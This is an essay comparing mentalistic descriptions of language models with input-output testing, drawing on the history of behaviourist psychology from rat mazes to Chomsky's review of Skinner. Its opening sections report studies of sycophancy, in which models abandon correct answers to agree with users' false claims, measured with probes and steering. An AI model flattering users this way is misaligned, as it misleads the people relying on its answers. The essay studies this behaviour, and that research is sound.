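# Whether mentalistic descriptions of language models predict their behaviour better than input-output testing

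## What is being compared

Someone using a mentalistic description of a system predicts what the system will do from states such as beliefs, preferences, intentions or character traits. In input-output testing, a tester gives the system inputs, records its outputs, and predicts further outputs from that record alone. Psychologists once disputed whether they needed inner states to predict behaviour, and a similar dispute now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The dispute matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every input it will receive in use.

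Take a multiple-choice question whose right answer is helium. In an example from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), a model picks helium when it sees the question alone, and hydrogen once the user claims that hydrogen is the answer. Researchers call this sycophancy. A tester can describe it as a rate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. (On half of those questions the model had started out wrong and the user suggested the right answer, so the figures measure giving way in general.)

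The other description is that the model wants to please. Training could plausibly produce such a desire, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

For another question of the same kind, both descriptions predict agreement, but only the rate predicts how often. Their predictions differ for kinds of prompt nobody has tried, such as one where a textbook makes the false claim instead of the user, or one where the user will never see the answer. A tester who has a rate only for user claims must either assume that the 78% still applies or make no forecast. If the model wishes to please the user, its tendency to agree should weaken when the claim isn't the user's, and weaken again when the user won't see the answer.

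Shapira and colleagues tested four current models, varying who made a claim and who would see the answer. Claims from experts and reference works swayed the models far more often than the user's own opinion did, although an unsupported claim from a third party swayed them less. When the prompt stated that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's false claim swayed them about as much as before, and separate checks confirmed that the models could use the information about who was watching. Describing the models as wishing to please the user therefore predicted their behaviour poorly. A defender could reply that training left a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on an audience, but attributing a wish to the models would then add no predictions beyond those the habit already gives.

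The bare rate did no better, because it contains nothing about the textbook. A third description did predict the results, namely that the model treats claims in its prompt as evidence and weighs them by how reliable the source looks. If so, a source with a stated accuracy of 90% should sway the model more than one with 50% or 20%, and it did. One can state this description in mental terms (the model trusts textbooks) or without them (an asserted answer shifts the output by an amount that depends on the source). The experiment therefore counts against one mentalistic description but leaves the general question open.

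### How a language model works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. It takes in text and returns the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights on huge amounts of human writing so that the words that actually occur become more probable. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that models learn a good deal of grammar and word meaning in the process, because these help predict the next word. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

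In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers, varies. In a chat, the program feeds the conversation so far back in at every turn (Frankish 2024, *What are large language models doing?*), so a user's false claim remains part of the input. The program draws the next piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore give "helium" on one run and "hydrogen" on the next, so testers often repeat a question many times. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is also output and may or may not describe what produced the answer.

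A language model turns a prompt into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every prompt. The model computes them in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each piece of text. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, each list has 3,584 numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from such lists. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes for sycophancy on short conversations in which the user makes a claim and the assistant agrees. They labelled each conversation by whether the claim was false. Their simplest probe multiplies each number in one list by a fitted weight and turns the sum into a score. A successful probe shows that the lists contain information about the property, though the model may not use it.

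Steering tests whether a model uses a direction *v*, a list of the same length as *h*, to produce its output. The experimenter replaces *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change, and observes the output. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used the direction that separates a model acting as a sceptic from the same model acting as an ordinary assistant. Adding it inside Google's Gemma 2 27B cut the rate at which the model sided with the user's stated opinion by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60%. Random directions of the same size barely changed Gemma's rate. They did change the rate in another model, Qwen 3 32B, so part of the effect there may come from adding any direction of that size.

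### Vocabulary and evidence

People who argue about mentalistic description often conflate two questions. The first is whether the description uses mental terms, and the second is whether the forecaster sees only inputs and outputs or the activations too. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second.

| | Inputs and outputs only | Activations as well |
|---|---|---|
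| **No mental terms** | A failure rate over a set of prompts | A component that carries the user's stated answer forward |
| **Mental terms** | A degree of belief inferred from several answers | A trait such as sycophancy, scored from the activations |

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gives a typical example of a failure rate. Its 4,950 prompts state an opinion and ask the model to agree, and each reply scores 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. Such a rate depends on the prompts used. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven ways of challenging a model's answer, from "Are you sure?" to an order to correct itself immediately, and found more agreement when the user was more aggressive. Rates also vary between models, which an average hides. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic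 AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite an earlier finding that, when users simply stated an opinion, seven model families agreed with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Inferring a belief from a model's answers uses the same kind of record as input-output testing. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models a patient's data and asked sixteen questions whose answers all depend on whether the patient has kidney disease. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. From some of the answers, and without looking at the model's activations, they worked out a single number for each patient, which they treat as the model's degree of belief. They then used that number to predict the remaining answers.

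Chen and colleagues did look inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their findings can be described without attributing wants, opinions or other mental states to it. Attention heads are components that move information from one place in the text to another. A small set of early heads carries the user's stated answer to the end of the prompt, several layers before the model arrives at its own answer. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the model's agreement with the user and only slightly reduced its accuracy on plain questions. Largely the same heads were involved when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. The question "Are you sure?", which doesn't suggest an answer, mostly involved other heads.

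To read a trait from the activations, researchers first need a direction for it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built one for each of 240 traits by prompting a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and taking the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. The trait score is how far a new list of activations lies along that direction. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) takes such a score for "sycophantic" at the last piece of the prompt, before the model starts writing, so the score can be used to forecast the answer. The label on a direction is still a hypothesis. Kelkar and colleagues expected that steering Gemma towards the role of peacekeeper would make it more agreeable, but found no reliable effect. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore records both trait scores and the model's behaviour, such as how many dollars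 it shares in a game.

Whether to look inside a model and whether to describe it in mental terms are separate questions. If activations improve a forecast, that favours looking inside the model. It favours mental terms only if a mental reading of the activations predicts better than a non-mental one. A test of the vocabulary therefore has to compare mental and non-mental descriptions based on the same evidence.

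The mentalistic and behavioural vocabularies overlap somewhat, because some mental terms are defined by behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model "knows" the right answer, meaning that it gives that answer to a neutral prompt. Replacing "knows" with that definition would leave every prediction unchanged. A mental term helps with prediction only when it leads to predictions that its definition didn't already contain.

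### A fair comparison

A fair comparison specifies the behaviour to be predicted, gives both forecasters the same data, and scores their predictions about new conditions. In the helium case, the behaviour could be whether the model's final answer matches the false claim. Both forecasters would study the same transcripts, then write down what they expect the model to answer when, for example, a lookup tool returns a false answer.

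It is hard to give both methods equal data, because anyone who forecasts with the word "wants" also draws on a lifetime of experience with people who want things. Using that experience is legitimate, and it may be the main advantage of mental vocabulary, but forecasters who rely on input-output testing should then be free to use background knowledge too, such as how earlier models behaved. They should also use a good statistical model, with separate terms for the source, wording and topic of a claim. Such a model uses the same transcripts and is much harder to beat than an overall average.

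The natural baseline for a probe that reads a model's activations is a classifier that reads only the text and learns from the same labels. Wu and Wei noticed that in many publicly available safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, so a probe can score well even if the activations add nothing. They built new data from pairs of examples that match except in the words that decide the label, kept the 36,000 test examples for each task separate from the training examples, and recorded their forecasts for larger models before testing those models.

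New conditions matter because almost any description can be made to fit past behaviour. A table of every prompt and its output fits perfectly but can't predict the output for a new prompt. A wish to please can also be made to fit if, whenever the model disagrees with a user, a forecaster may add that it also wished to look honest. Smolin and Wilder show mathematically that a single number can encode any behaviour if one may choose any rule for turning a belief into answers. They therefore restrict the rules beforehand. For example, as the degree of belief that a patient is ill rises, no answer may become first more likely and then less likely.

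Test conditions can be new to different degrees. A new question in a familiar wording is a mild test, and a description that passes only this test may capture little more than the wording. Smolin and Wilder also fitted their model on two ways of posing a decision and tested it on a third, and fitted it on two subject areas and tested it on another.

### Reading the scores

AUC (also AUROC) suits yes-or-no behaviour. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model agrees with the user on two prompts out of five. A forecaster had scored those two prompts 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each prompt where the model agreed with each where it didn't gives six pairs. The forecaster ranked five of them correctly and got only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 wrong, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a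 perfect ranking gives 1. Wu and Wei report the error as 1 minus the AUC. With plenty of labels, their more elaborate probe for telling true statements from false ones had an error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the largest, or AUCs of 0.82 and about 0.94.

AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the prompts. A forecaster who knows just the overall rate would give all five prompts 0.4. This exactly matches how often the model agrees, but the forecaster would get an AUC of 0.5 because ties count half.

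The usual score for numerical answers is the share of variance explained, or R². Suppose a model puts four patients' chances of disease at 20, 40, 60 and 80%. Their average is 50, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,000. If a forecaster predicts 30, 40, 60 and 70, the squared errors add up to 200, a tenth of that, so R² is 0.9. Predicting 50 every time gives an R² of 0. Predicting 2, 4, 6 and 8 puts the patients in perfect order but gives an R² far below 0, which is a reason to report a ranking score as well as R², as Smolin and Wilder do. For the most capable models, when the forecaster had seen the same kinds of question before, they report a ranking score (AUC extended to answers that aren't just yes or no) between 0.8 and 0.95 and an R² between 0.6 and 0.9.

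### Prediction and minds

Accurate predictions from a mentalistic description would not show that a model has a mind. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Anyone who attributed that belief to the program could predict that it would send Sally, who wants to visit the town where Balzac married, to Berdychiv. Whether the program believes it depends on what a belief is. On what Frankish calls deep theories, beliefs are internal states that represent the world and feed into reasoning, so successful prediction does not settle whether the program has them. On shallow theories, to believe something is to be disposed to respond in the appropriate ways, so successful prediction is most of what is needed to show that the program has the belief. Shallow theories include Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and interpretationism, the view that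 a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its actions well enough.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the shallow view for practical purposes, and mentions that one could instead drop mental terms and rely on behavioural tests alone. Smolin and Wilder set aside the philosophical question, so a sceptic can accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

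Even someone who accepts the shallow view can reject some mentalistic descriptions of language models. Frankish accepts it and grants the models a great many beliefs, but he sees no reason to credit them with a desire to inform or comfort anyone, because they have no needs that communication would serve. The only desire he grants them is to play a game of producing suitable replies. By that reasoning, the model that switched to hydrogen had no wish to please. Nor does poor prediction show that a model has no beliefs, since people also contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs.

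## The experiments and arguments against behaviourism

Psychologists were arguing about whether a rat in a maze expects food decades before anyone asked whether a chatbot wants to please its user. Behaviourists held that they could explain the rat's behaviour by stimuli, responses and their history. The usual account is only partly right in saying that experiments with rats showed they couldn't, and that the linguist Noam Chomsky then ended behaviourism with *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Behaviourists disagreed with one another about inner states, and one of the most famous of the rat experiments has mostly failed to replicate.

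### What behaviourists disagreed about

John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism in 1913, wanted psychologists to predict and control behaviour and to stop asking people to report on their own minds. He thought that once psychology was complete, anyone who knew the stimulus could predict the response.

Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, leading theorists of the next generation, both used unobserved variables. In a simplified form of Hull's 1943 theory, the tendency to make a response is E = H × D. Habit strength, H, grows each time a reward follows the response in the presence of a particular stimulus, and drive, D, rises with the hours since the animal last ate. Hull thus tied both variables to things an experimenter can count. Tolman's variables sounded more mental. He credited rats with expectations, and later with a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, but he defined these states by the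 conditions that produce them and the behaviour that follows. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that people misread Tolman's 1948 paper on such maps as a renunciation of behaviourism.

*What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner* (2026) recounts that Skinner credited Watson's book *Behaviorism* with bringing him into psychology. Skinner didn't deny that inner states exist, but he thought psychologists could do without them. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he described a three-link chain in which an experimenter keeps water from a rat, the rat becomes thirsty, and the rat drinks. If the only evidence that the rat is thirsty is how long it has gone without water, then someone who knows the number of hours can't forecast any better by adding that the rat is thirsty. Skinner granted that someone who could measure thirst independently could predict drinking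 without knowing the history. But he thought psychologists seldom had such a measurement, and that anyone who wanted to change the behaviour would still have to change the rat's access to water. The philosopher Carl Hempel and the psychologist Neal Miller both argued that the middle link was useful, but by Skinner's argument, anyone who appeals to thirst must still produce a forecast that the history alone would not have given.

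Skinner's approach could yield precise forecasts. Richard Herrnstein (1961), a former student of his, let pigeons peck at two keys that paid out grain at irregular intervals, one more often than the other. The birds divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the rewards they got:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the pecks at each key and R₁ and R₂ the rewards from it. If the left key yields 30 rewards an hour and the right key 10, this "matching law" predicts that 75% of the pecks will go to the left. It also gives experimenters a number to check at reward rates the pigeon has never met, which they couldn't get from knowing only that the pigeon wants grain. Later experimenters often found that animals favour the richer key somewhat less than the formula implies. The law also describes behaviour after the animal has had plenty of time with both keys, so it can't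 help much with an animal whose circumstances have just changed. Tolman's experiments studied animals in that position.

### Learning without reward

According to Hull's 1943 theory, a rat that finds no food in a maze should build up little habit strength, however often it walks through. Hugh Blodgett (1929) had already reported results that seemed to conflict with this, and Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) repeated his experiment on a larger scale. They put hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day and counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never found any, and a third found none until day 11.

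If food builds the habit, the third group should have begun to improve only after day 11, and then gradually, like beginners. If those rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to hurry to an empty box, their errors should have dropped at once. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning*, named after psychologists' term for the effect, shows that they did. On day 12, after a single reward, the rats did as well as those that had found food throughout.

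One answer from defenders of stimulus-response theory was that exploring is itself rewarding because it satisfies an exploratory drive. They pointed to a slight fall in errors before any food appeared. Chomsky objects that this answer is empty if the only evidence for the drive is that the rats learned.

Hull's other answer, in his later theory, was to change the equation to E = H × D × K (leaving out some terms), where K, the incentive, depends on how much reward the animal has been getting. He also allowed a trivial reward, such as getting out of the maze, to build H. Suppose that at one junction H is 6 for the correct turn and 4 for the wrong one, that D is 1, and that K is 0.2 while the maze holds no food. The two values of E then differ by only 0.4, and random fluctuations often send the rat the wrong way. If one meal raises K to 1, the difference grows to 2, and the rat makes far fewer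 errors without having learned any new turns. Kenneth Spence, Hull's close collaborator, used a similar variable and traced it to small anticipatory responses, such as salivating, that the sights of the maze come to trigger.

With K in the equation, Hull's followers predict the same sudden drop as Tolman, so this experiment can't show which theory is right. It counts against Hull's theory without K, and against the assumption that an animal's performance shows everything it has learned. But Hull rescued his theory by adding another unobserved quantity, and it is hard to tell a rat with a high K from a rat that expects food.

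The experiment also did not show what the rats had learned. According to the caption in Macmillan, they had formed a cognitive map, but they ran the same maze before and after the food appeared, so they could have done just as well by memorising a series of turns.

### The sunburst maze

A mental map should be most useful when the familiar route is blocked. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish (1946) trained 56 rats to cross a round table, enter a short walled alley and follow a winding raised path to food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. After each rat had completed five full runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 straight paths to the table, arranged like the sun's rays. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

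Rats that had learned a response should have taken path 9 or 10, next to the blocked alley, because these required nearly the same movement as the blocked alley. Rats that had learned a map should have taken path 6, even though they had never used it. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took path 6, and three others made no choice. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, puts the share that took path 9 or 10 at only 9.5%.

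A lamp, the only light in the room, stood behind the food in both training and test, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence for a map. Rats that simply walked towards the lamp would have ended up in much the same place. Tolman's team replied that the rats saw the lamp from a different angle in the test, so rats drawn to it should also have strayed onto paths 5 and 7. Only 4% and 6% of the rats took those paths. George Gentry and his colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 1947, pointed out that a rat with a map should have strayed too, because paths 5 and 7 also ended near the food and lay only ten degrees to either side of path 6. Neither explanation therefore accounts well for the sharp peak at path 6, and Kim raises the possibility that it was chance.

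Replications support that suspicion. Gentry's team used the same maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths had the same length. Tolman's team had predicted that more rats would take the shortcut with more training, so Gentry's team also tried nine extra runs. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze.

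| Experiment | Took the shortcut | Took a path next to the blocked alley |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, rats | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry and colleagues, rats | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gentry and colleagues, rats with nine extra runs | 0% | 30% |
| Wilson and Wilson, people, no light near the goal | 5% | 35% |

In 1948 Gentry and two colleagues built a maze in which the paths next to the blocked route pointed away from the food. Of 80 rats, 42 took one of those paths anyway, and 4 took the shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including Tolman's, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in 17% of the experiments. Most of those results are weak. One involved four blind rats, and another came from a laboratory that couldn't repeat it. In virtual mazes, some of the people who took the shortcut were steering by the light.

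These failures only partly favour the stimulus-response account. Subjects preferred the paths next to the old route in 32% of the experiments, and in 26% they had no clear preference, which neither theory predicted. Gentry's team also found that untrained rats tended to choose the neighbouring paths as long as the old alley was still in place, so some of that preference doesn't come from a learned response. The people in Wilson and Wilson's virtual maze mostly missed the shortcut too. Few psychologists would conclude from this that people don't know where places are, so a rat's failure in this maze isn't good evidence that rats don't know.

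Tolman's team had more success with a cross-shaped maze in a second 1946 study. The rats started from opposite ends on different trials. For eight of them, the food was always in the same place, so they had to turn right on some trials and left on others. The other eight had to make the same turn every time, which took them to different places. All of the first group learned within eight trials, while five of the second group still hadn't learned after 72. A theory that treats learning as the strengthening of particular turns predicts that the second group would learn faster.

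Frank Restle (1957) reviewed the conflicting results of the many experiments of this kind that followed, and concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners. They use whichever cues reliably lead to food, and they learn faster when there are more of them. A lit room full of furniture has many cues to place, but in a bare or dark room the rat has little to go on except its own movements. On this reading, "knowing the place" means responding to a collection of sights, sounds and smells, which a stimulus-response theorist can accept. Duvelle and Grieves report that Ritchie's rats had used such a cue in a cross-shaped maze, orienting towards their home cages in the same room, and that their performance changed dramatically when he took the cages away.

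Restle's account predicts what a rat will do in a new room better than calling the rat a place learner does, because he says which rooms should favour which behaviour. Mental maps may still be needed to explain other cases. Kim cites a 2020 experiment in which bats flew home by straight routes they had apparently never used, though he adds that they may have used an unnoticed landmark.

### Making the food worthless

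Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) found a cleaner way to distinguish habits from actions aimed at a result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, with no lever available, they made one of the foods repulsive by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

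If reward only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, both groups should press equally, because the illness happened away from the lever and left that link unchanged. If a rat instead presses because it wants the pellets and believes that pressing produces them, it should press less once those pellets disgust it. The rats whose earned food had become repulsive did press less.

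No pellets arrived during the test. If they had, their nasty taste could have punished each press and weakened the habit, which a stimulus-response theorist would also expect. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike one of the foods it used to eat in the box, so neither fear nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference between the groups.

Spence's incentive variable could explain this result if the lever had come to trigger anticipatory responses to that particular food and the illness put an end to them. Dickinson and his colleagues made this explanation harder to maintain in 1996, when they trained rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that used to earn it. The pole looked the same whichever way a rat was about to push it, so the difference couldn't come from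 what the rat saw. A stimulus-response theorist can still add an internal cue for each movement, linked to the food that follows it and sensitive to that food's current value, but the theory then contains something very close to a belief about what each movement produces.

Adams (1982) found that describing rats in terms of wants and beliefs stops predicting their behaviour after enough training. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others 500, then made the food repulsive. The rats with 100 rewarded presses cut back, while those with 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. The rats with 500 had noticed that the food was bad but pressed anyway, as the old stimulus-response account had predicted all the rats would.

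So the better description depends on how the behaviour was learned, not only on how much it was practised. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that pressing became insensitive to the food's value sooner when rewards depended partly on the passage of time than when they depended on the number of presses. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave rats two actions that each earned a different food, and found that the rats stayed sensitive to the foods' value even after extended training. The effect of long practice has been hard to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and her colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts.

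Shapira and colleagues used the same logic in their private-grader test. They removed the models' supposed reason for agreeing with the user, much as Adams removed the rats' reason for pressing. The models kept agreeing, just as the heavily trained rats kept pressing.

### Chomsky's review

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended the approach from rats and pigeons to speech. Skinner wanted to explain what people say by the stimuli around them, the reinforcement they have had and what they have recently been deprived of. A reinforcer is any event that makes the response before it more frequent. Chomsky accepts that these terms have a fairly clear meaning in an experiment with a lever and pellets, but objects that Skinner stretched them until nobody could use them to predict anything.

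Chomsky criticised Skinner's use of the term "stimulus". Skinner said that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky replied that the person might instead have said that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, or asked whether anyone remembers last summer's camping trip. Skinner could name a different controlling property for each remark, but only after hearing it. Chomsky added that he had often used the word "Moscow" although the city had never stimulated him.

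The term "reinforcement" has a similar problem. In Skinner's examples, a child is reinforced by imitating aeroplane noises, and a writer is reinforced by readers who live centuries later. A reinforcer therefore need not reach the person or even exist yet. Chomsky concludes that "X is reinforced by Y" has become a loose way of saying that X wants, likes or hopes for Y. Skinner's term keeps the mentalistic description but blurs the differences between wanting and hoping.

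Chomsky's more constructive argument starts from the fact that people constantly understand sentences they have never met, which needn't resemble familiar ones in any simple way. He proposed that speakers have internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language, and that they recognise a new sentence because the rules generate it. Skinner's explanation was that speakers learn frames with a gap, so someone who has said "the boy's gun" and "the boy's shoe" can go on to say "the boy's bicycle". This works for simple phrases, but Chomsky denied that a shared frame could account for new sentences in general.

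Chomsky, like Skinner, accepts studying only inputs and outputs. He says that without evidence from the brain, researchers have only the record of inputs and responses, and the problem is to describe how the responses depend on the inputs. He objects to Skinner's assumption that this dependence is simple and that the speaker contributes almost nothing to it. For Chomsky, a grammar describes which sentences a person could understand, and he does not claim that it predicts what the person will say next. Neither author wrote down forecasts about new speech and scored them, as a fair comparison would require. In his preface to a 1967 reprint, Chomsky said that he knew of no attempt to answer his criticisms.

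Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist sympathetic to Skinner, published a reply to Chomsky's review of *Verbal Behavior* in 1970. He read the book as a hypothesis that the principles found in the laboratory are enough to explain speech, and argued that being untested did not make it false. He also pointed out that Chomsky spent pages attacking the theory that reward works by reducing a drive, which Skinner rejected, as Chomsky himself notes in passing. Chomsky had objected that someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or many other things. MacCorquodale replied that, in Skinner's account, a remark depends on the stimulus together with who is listening, what someone has just asked and what the speaker needs. A visitor who is asked which school the painting belongs to, for example, is much more likely to say "Dutch". MacCorquodale also thought that a grammar describes the regularities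 in speech but doesn't explain what causes a speaker to produce a particular sentence.

MacCorquodale was right about drive reduction, and right that experimenters could test claims about what controls a remark by varying the circumstances. Chomsky's own footnotes mention several dozen earlier experiments of this kind, mostly with positive results. People used more plural nouns, for example, when the experimenter said "good" after each one, usually without noticing this. But even with MacCorquodale's defence, Skinner's account predicts ordinary conversation only if someone says beforehand which circumstances will lead to which remark, and Skinner hardly ever does this in his book. Even *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (2017), which criticises textbooks for treating the debate as if Chomsky had won, concedes that Skinner overstated his case.

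Language models also complicate Chomsky's argument. They learn grammar by predicting text, which shows that a learner can get much further from examples than his review suggests. But they need vastly more text than a child hears, and their weights contribute more than the trivial amount Skinner attributed to a learner's internal workings.

### Was behaviourism refuted?

Experiments refuted some behaviourist claims. Rats learn about a maze before food gives them a reason to show it, and their lever pressing can depend on how much they currently value the food, which a fixed link between stimulus and response can't explain. Other parts of behaviourism have held up. The matching law holds whether or not pigeons have expectations, and *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* (2024) describes how therapists have used the categories of *Verbal Behavior* to teach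 language to children with developmental delays. Critics who call AI testing behaviourist would need to say which of these views they mean.

The view that experiments cleanly defeated behaviourism also rests partly on results that few people checked. Tolman's 1948 paper, which used the sunburst result to argue for cognitive maps, had been cited 4,284 times by May 2025, according to Duvelle and Grieves. Six of the 12 published attempts to replicate that result had fewer than ten citations each. Kim knows of no paper by Tolman, and no psychology textbook, that mentions the early failures to replicate the result.

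Skinner's argument about the middle link is harder to refute with experiments like these, because everything that happened to the rats is part of their history. A follower of his could write a rule that rats press less for a food that has made them ill, unless they have earned it hundreds of times. But someone who thought that the rats wanted the pellets and knew that pressing produced them could have predicted the drop before anyone had seen it. They could also have predicted that letting a rat eat its fill of the pellets just before the test would reduce pressing, as later experimenters found. The mentalistic description correctly predicted behaviour in new conditions where the stimulus-response account was wrong. But it gave no reason to expect that 500 rewarded presses would be enough to make the rats keep pressing whatever the food was worth to them, and Adams had to find that out by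 testing them.

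## Can unobserved states add to prediction?

Skinner's argument that thirst adds nothing to a prediction based on hours without water applies to any science that refers to unobservable states. Hempel thought such states useful, but in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) he first put the case against them as sharply as he could. He found the same argument in Hull, who had asked why anyone should use several equations where one would do.

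### The theoretician's dilemma

A psychologist never needs a theory about unobserved states to predict some observations from others. If the states reliably connect the observations, a law can state that connection directly without mentioning the states, and if they don't, the states are useless for prediction.

Hempel illustrates the argument with floating. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is false of hollow iron balls and some heavy woods. A better law is that a solid body floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so one can state the law using only weight and volume and still make the same predictions.

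Most theoretical terms have no such definition. The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that scientists could still do without them, in a sense. For any theory whose proofs can be checked mechanically, and any division of its vocabulary into observational words and the rest, there is a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. Craig's method is to collect every consequence of the original theory that contains only observational words and make each one an axiom in one form or another. For a theory of thirst, this would give an endless list of sentences about hours without water and millilitres drunk, with no mention of thirst.

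Hempel accepted Craig's theorem but thought scientists would be foolish to use the replacement, because it is an infinite, unmanageable list that wouldn't lead them to new ideas. He also argued that it can't replace the original theory in inductive reasoning, where the evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. In his deliberately simple example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. A chemist who finds a lump with all five symptoms will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it cool. But the theory doesn't strictly imply that the lump will catch fire, since another substance might share these symptoms. The only observational sentences that follow from the theory are logical truisms, so Craig's replacement consists entirely of truisms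 and the chemist couldn't use it to predict the fire.

A follower of Skinner could add the missing rule that things with these five symptoms usually catch fire. The rule restores the forecast, but someone has to justify it before anyone has heated such a lump. The chemist can do this from what she knows about phosphorus. I think this is the best case for unobserved states, because they let us use evidence from one kind of situation to make predictions about another. Once enough lumps have burned, though, the rule predicts as well as the theory.

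Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later called the picture of theories behind his essay misleading. But the phosphorus argument relies on only one idea from that picture, that one thing can have several symptoms.

### Counting the links

In "Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts" (1959), Neal Miller answered Skinner about thirst by considering several of its symptoms. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine it will tolerate in the water. Linking every cause directly to every measure takes nine links. If the three causes all affect thirst and thirst affects the three measures, only six are needed.

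| Causes and measures | Direct links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 20 |

The top row shows Skinner's three-link chain, in which the extra variable only makes the theory longer. Miller's reply requires several causes and several measures.

A shorter theory needn't predict better, but this one also makes predictions that could prove false. Suppose each measure depends on the treatment only through thirst, and rises whenever thirst rises. If rats drink 10 millilitres after 12 hours without water and also 10 after a certain dose of salt, the two treatments must have made them equally thirsty. So the rats must also press the lever equally fast and tolerate equal amounts of quinine. If the deprived rats press 20 times a minute, an experimenter can predict the same rate for the rats given salt before she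 has tested them with a lever. With nine separate links, any rate would have been possible. If the rats given salt press 8 times a minute, and the gap is too large to be noise, thirst is not a single variable.

The same reasoning holds for causal chains in general. In an example that Glymour and Cheng discuss, the number of unmarried people affects the number of cats, which affects the number of mice. Someone who already knows how many cats there are learns nothing more about the number of mice from the number of unmarried people. Likewise, if salt affects drinking only through thirst, a forecaster who knows how thirsty the rat is gains nothing from knowing about the salt.

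Miller and two colleagues had already found a case where the measures of hunger disagree. In 1950 they reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate far more than normal rats when food was freely available, but worked less hard for food and were put off it by less quinine. A single hunger variable can't predict both results.

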